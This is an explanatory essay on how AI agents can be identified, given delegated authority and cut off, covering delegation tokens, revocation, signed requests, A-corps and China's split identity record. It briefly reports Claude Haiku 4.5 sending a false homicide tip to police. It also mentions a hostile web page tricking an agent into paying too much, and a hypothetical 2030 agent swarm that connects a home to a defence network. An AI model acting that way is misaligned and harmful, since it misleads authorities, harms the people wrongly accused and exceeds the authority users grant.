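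A perfect credential would not guarantee good behaviour. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a model can give different outputs for the same input, so checking what an agent is can't establish what it will do. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had attached such a credential to its false homicide tip, the Philadelphia police would still have received the tip, but they would have known at once that a machine wrote it and which company to call.

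### A booking with a delegated credential

Many of the proposals build on two existing standards. OAuth lets people share limited access to an account, and OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who owns the account, as when someone uses a Google account to log in to another company's website. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends both standards to agents.

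Suppose Maria, a patient, wants an agent to book a check-up and pay the dentist's $20 deposit. She logs in to an identity provider, an organisation that vouches for her identity, and it issues a token that describes her. She or the AI company then registers the agent, which receives its own token with an identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities. Finally, Maria signs a delegation token that links the other two.

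| Part of the delegation token | In Maria's case |
|---|---|
| Who gives the authority | A reference to Maria's token |
| Who receives it | A reference to the agent's token |
| Scope | Book or cancel one check-up at this practice, and spend up to $20 |
| Expiry | Friday at 6 p.m. |
| Where to check for cancellation | A web address that reports whether the token is still valid |
| Signature | Maria's, so that nobody else can change the terms |

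When the agent contacts the dentist, the dentist's software checks that Maria signed the token, that she hasn't cancelled it, and that the request falls within its scope. In stricter designs, the agent also signs each request with a private key that it never shares. A thief who copies the token can't use it without that key, whereas anyone who steals an API key can use it.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, explains why the token should list both Maria and the agent. Agents often act under their owner's login, so a website's records don't show whether the person or the software took an action. If the token lists both, the records show who authorised the action and which agent carried it out. Few organisations work this way yet. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 21.9% of organisations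 treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

The scope also protects Maria from her own agent. If a hostile web page tricks the agent into trying to pay $500, the dentist's software rejects the payment. South and colleagues want ordinary software to enforce such limits because a model can misread its instructions. To turn "nothing expensive" into a limit of $20, they suggest that a model draft the rule and Maria approve it. This works for one booking, but South warns that people who face thousands of approval requests will start granting them without reading them.

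### Taking permission back

If Maria changes her mind on Thursday, she can cancel the token. A website that looks up the token's status at every request will then refuse the agent, but each lookup reveals to the status service's operator which website the agent is using. A website that accepts any unexpired token avoids this disclosure, but will keep accepting Maria's cancelled token until Friday evening.

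Cancelling an agent's permission is harder once the agent has passed it on. Some token formats let an agent give a helper a more limited copy of its token without contacting the issuer. South considers cancelling these copies a largely unsolved problem, because news of Maria's decision may not reach a website that holds only a copy.

One remedy in the report is to limit how many times an agent may use a token. An agent that sends one request a second could send 3,600 before a one-hour token expired. If the token allowed only five requests, a late cancellation could expose Maria to at most five unwanted ones.

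### Who learns what

Other proposals reveal less about the user than Maria's token does, or reveal it to different people. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual running copies of an AI system. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), each identifier would link the copy to an accountable party. A website could identify the copy without learning who had instructed it.

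Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF, identifies the company that runs the agent. The agent signs its web requests, and the website can check the signature whatever address the requests come from. A shop could then admit one company's agents and refuse unknown software, even if both used the same data centre. South writes that Cloudflare and Vercel, a web hosting company, are working on it with Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents. The signature contains no information about the customer, so a shop that wants to stop one abusive user still needs the agent company's help.

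Payment companies need firmer evidence of what the customer agreed to. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a shopper signs a general instruction and later signs the specific purchase. The agent can sign instead if the purchase exactly meets conditions the shopper set in advance. Visa has a separate protocol that authenticates agents to merchants.

Some legal scholars would go further and give agents a legal form. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which could own property, make contracts and be sued. AIs would run each A-corp and identifiable humans would own it. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, so a dentist who received a false booking with a certificate could trace it to the owners. The owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

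Arbel and colleagues also want the law to be able to penalise the agents themselves, which requires deciding which pieces of software count as one agent with stable goals. They argue that competition would settle this. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, and an A-corp would hold both. Managers that gave control to AIs with different goals would lose those resources, and badly run A-corps would go bankrupt. The A-corps that survived would have consistent goals and would try to avoid fines.

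The part about owners is close to ordinary company law, and straw owners could defeat it just as straw customers defeat identity checks. The part about penalties depends on a forecast of how AI-run companies would behave. An A-corp set up for one fraud, with a few dollars of computing credit, would also have very little to lose.

NIST, the US government's standards body, has so far mostly gathered opinions. In February its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asking whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how organisations should issue and revoke agents' keys. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration project. But the centre's page, NCCoE's *Software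 and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for superintelligence), describes a demonstration as only one possible outcome.

NIST staff also wrote about the subject in *Back to the Future* (Fisher, August 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, October 2026). The concept paper focuses on agents inside organisations, where an employer already knows its staff. A way of identifying those agents wouldn't settle what a stranger's agent should have to show a public website.

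| Credential | What the website learns | Who can find the person | Who can cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which copy is acting, and facts about it | The accountable party, if it keeps records | Probably whoever issued it |
| Signed web request | Which company runs the agent | That company, from its accounts | That company, or a website that refuses its signature |
| Delegation token | The agent, its scope, and whatever the token reveals about the user | The identity provider, and the website if the token includes a name | The user |
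| A-corp certificate | Which A-corp is acting | Whoever can look up its owners | Whoever granted the agent its permissions, usually an AI manager |
| China's split record | That a verified person or organisation is behind the agent | A legal authority that compels two agencies | A state agency, at the government's request |

### China's split record

Johan Helsingius kept one table that matched his users' anonymous addresses to their real ones, and a court could demand it. The Chinese national system that He and colleagues helped build divides the equivalent table between two government bodies, a design they call split-knowledge binding.

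Suppose Li runs an agent on her laptop. She opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), a body under China's economic planning agency. The app sends her to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which checks her legal identity and her face. The ministry tells SIC only that she is a real, verified person, and gives it a reference number for her. SIC always receives the same number for Li, but any other service would receive a different one, so services can't use the numbers to match their records on her.

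Li goes through this check once. She then installs a connector from SIC on her laptop, and the agent creates a private key and a matching public key. SIC records the public key beside her reference number and issues a credential showing that the agent belongs to a verified person, without showing who. The national internet registry gives the agent a public address that resembles an email address. When the agent uses a service that requires accountability, the connector produces a new proof for each call, and the service keeps it.

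| Holder | What it can connect | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number to Li's name | Li's agent |
| State Information Center | The reference number to Li's agent | Li's name |
| A business | The agent to what it did there | The reference number and Li's name |

If the agent defrauds a shop, the shop can show its stored proof to the authorities. A legal authority orders SIC to hand over the reference number for that agent, and then orders the ministry to say whose number it is, so only the legal authority can link the agent to a person.

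This arrangement has advantages over a single database. A thief who broke into the shop would find no names, unlike the hackers who breached Nate and Cyworld. A leak or a corrupt official at either agency would expose only half the record.

He and colleagues concede that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone, and that the Chinese authorities can lawfully do so. The barriers are legal and procedural, and no technical control would block an improper order. The system doesn't notify the person identified. Each agency may log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to look for abuse. SIC can also group all of one person's agents into a profile, and one more order would reveal that person's name.

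The separation between the two agencies may be weaker than it looks. Law enforcement is among the authorities that may trace an agent, and the ministry that holds the names also runs the police. For a police trace, only SIC's half has to come from outside the ministry.

If an authorised government agency formally requests it, SIC can also shut off all of a person's agents at once without learning the person's name. The authors have not settled which agencies may ask or how the person could appeal. Businesses have much less power, since a shop that blocks one of Li's agents can't stop her from linking another.

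He and colleagues wrote before the planned launch in the third quarter of 2026, when the system was only in internal testing. If it opened on schedule, a later version of their paper may give the number of agents and traces, though they warn that some government figures may remain secret. They also commit to not treating a low number of traces as proof of success, because it could simply mean that few people use the system.

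### Wallets and shared keys

A person could instead keep their own credentials in a digital wallet, as the European Union plans for its citizens. The holder decides what to reveal each time, so Li could prove that she was an adult without giving her name. If she revealed nothing that identified her and refused to cooperate later, a defrauded shop would have no built-in way to trace her.

Wallets can also reveal who a user is. According to He and colleagues, the EU's current technical plans have a credential carry the same signature from its issuer every time the holder shows it. An issuer that obtained a website's records could recognise the signature and link the visit to the person. EU law forbids such tracking without the user's permission, but the technology doesn't prevent it.

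A cryptographic threshold scheme makes tracing computationally impossible unless enough separate parties cooperate, for example any three of five key holders. He and colleagues accept that this resists abuse better than their own system. They object that institutions would have to manage keys for a whole country, that a lawful trace would fail if too few holders were available, and that the state would in practice appoint the holders.

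The last objection is the most important. Cryptography can require the holders to cooperate, but it can't make them independent. Suppose each holder would give in to one in ten improper requests, independently of the others. A system that needs two out of two holders would then fail for 1% of such requests, and one that needs three out of five would fail for about 0.9%. But if one government could give orders to every holder, it could make both systems fail whenever it wanted.

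He and colleagues suggest choosing between the designs by asking whether people have more reason to fear companies or the state. A state-held record protects people from companies by hiding their names from every business, while a wallet is safer if the state is the greater threat. They would not use a state-held record at all where courts can't restrain the officials who trace people. They decline to judge whether China's courts can do this, although by their own account the case for the system depends on it.

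### Agents that create other agents

Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030, in which someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant launches 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI calls because some of the agents connected the house to a defence contractor's network. By then several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

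Delegation tokens could help if each agent passed on less authority than it received, but limiting each token doesn't limit the agents' combined spending. Suppose Maria lets a travel agent spend $800, and it creates ten helpers with a limit of $300 each. Together, the helpers could spend $3,000. *Provable Authority* describes a protocol that deals with this by reserving part of the overall limit before it issues a single-use permission for each transaction. After two purchases of $300, it would refuse a third. However, whoever keeps the running total learns about every purchase.

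Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations. The Chinese system simplifies the problem by letting helpers share the parent agent's keys. A trace then leads to Li, which is enough for a claim against her, but it can't show which helper went wrong.

### One agent for a household

Suppose Maria, her husband and their teenage son share an agent that orders food and pays bills. If it orders 40 pizzas by mistake, it is unclear whose authority it was using. OAuth is designed for one person giving a program access to their own account, and South knows of no popular protocol for shared agents. In the report's example, a finance chief's agent answers questions in a group chat and reveals salaries that other members aren't allowed to see.

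One solution is to let the agent do only what every member of the group is allowed to do. In a family, that would stop it from paying bills, because the son can't use the bank account. The agent could instead act under the token of whoever gave the instruction, so the son's pizza order would be subject to a limit of, say, $30. But the agent would have to know who is speaking, and it could still read Maria's messages aloud to everyone in the kitchen.

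The family may also split up. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design called VERA, in which cancelling one link doesn't end access to a shared agent if another independent grant of permission remains. Maria could therefore withdraw her authority without cutting off her husband and son.

### A dissident's agent

Li might want her agent to send a foreign newspaper documents about corrupt officials. If the newspaper required a Chinese credential, the government she was exposing would hold both halves of her identity. He and colleagues would prefer a wallet in this situation. If she used a foreign company's agent that signed its requests, the newspaper would see only the company's name, but the company might have her account details. An anonymous token would reveal less.

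Hiding her name might not be enough to keep her anonymous. In the Chinese system an agent has the same public address everywhere, so services could track it by comparing records. Its tasks may also reveal who its owner is, for instance if it books appointments for a single household. The newspaper has little need for a credential, because it can check the documents.

### An agent with no credential

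A website may fail to detect an agent that has no credential. An agent that works in the user's own browser, like Brave's, clicks the same buttons from the same address as the user, and South considers the two nearly impossible to tell apart. A rule that agents must show credentials therefore catches mainly those that identify themselves or whose addresses reveal them. It also gives honest developers a reason to make their agents look like people. To keep out every unknown agent, a website would have to make human visitors prove that they are human.

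The dentist could instead set requirements according to what the agent is trying to do. Any software could read the opening hours. Even South and colleagues, who want credentials for consequential tasks, accept that searching the web needs no special authorisation. A booking could require the $20 deposit, which compensates the dentist for a lost hour regardless of who made the booking. Only access to a patient's records would require proof that the patient had authorised the agent.

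### Privacy objections

The same group's later paper, *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), considers several objections to its proposal. One is that the extra complexity would discourage developers. Another is that relying on OAuth and OpenID Connect would strengthen the large companies that already handle logins and let them watch more of what people do. South and colleagues reply that imperfect credentials are still worth adopting because they would improve security now.

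That is a fair answer to the complaint about complexity but a weak one to the complaint about surveillance, because websites that depend on a few identity providers will find it hard to replace them. The group's earlier paper has a better answer to the surveillance complaint, in which people hold their own credentials and reveal only the facts a website needs, without a central provider taking part in every check. However, cancellation is much better developed in OpenID Connect than in credentials of this kind.

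A lasting agent identifier can also be used to track the agent's owner. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for separate parts of life, such as work and home. This would limit tracking, but it would also let a badly behaved agent return to a website under another of its owner's credentials.

Security researchers have long opposed giving governments special access to encrypted data, arguing that it creates a tempting target for attackers, makes systems more complicated, and sets a precedent that other governments will follow. He and colleagues answer that their system has no single database to steal, and that dividing records between agencies adds less complexity than new cryptography would. They don't claim to have answered the argument about precedent. They also expect pressure to extend tracing from serious crime to minor offences, and recommend independent oversight, expiry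 dates for tracing powers, and published statistics, though their system doesn't include these safeguards.

### When optional credentials become compulsory

Supporters can also reply that nobody has to use a credential. He and colleagues emphasise that linking an agent to its owner is voluntary under present Chinese law, but add that the practical pressure to do so grows as more services require it. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption of A-corps to be enough, and consider legal mandates.

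Credentials could become compulsory even if nobody mandates them. Suppose 1,000 agents without credentials visit an online shop each month. The 900 honest ones bring in $1 of profit each, and the 100 abusive ones cost $5 each. The shop gains $400 overall, so it admits them all. If half of the honest agents then get credentials, the agents still without them bring in $450 and cost $500, so the shop does better by refusing them. The other 450 honest agents then need credentials to use the shop.

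As more shops reach that point, credentials become more useful, so more people get them, and visitors without them look worse to the shops that still admit them. South warns of a two-tier web in which identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. Companies such as Cloudflare protect many websites, so a single default setting could speed up the change. Something similar happened in email, where people who run their own servers now struggle to get their messages past large companies' filters.

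The outcome is not inevitable, because the shop refuses unknown agents only when abuse costs more than honest visitors bring in. If deposits and volume limits cut the cost of each abusive visit from $5 to $1, the shop would still gain $350 after half of the honest users had left the group. Agents that pass for human visitors would also still get in.

It matters which credential becomes standard. If websites require a company's signature, people can keep pseudonymous accounts with that company, but those who run agents at home may have to find someone to vouch for them. If websites require a government-verified identity, they will shut out many of the 800 million people without official ID. Legislators can limit what websites ask for. Chinese rules already bar platforms from demanding users' identity details if they have verified them through the police ministry's service. A broader rule could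 let websites ask only for what a task needs, so the dentist could require a deposit but not a passport.
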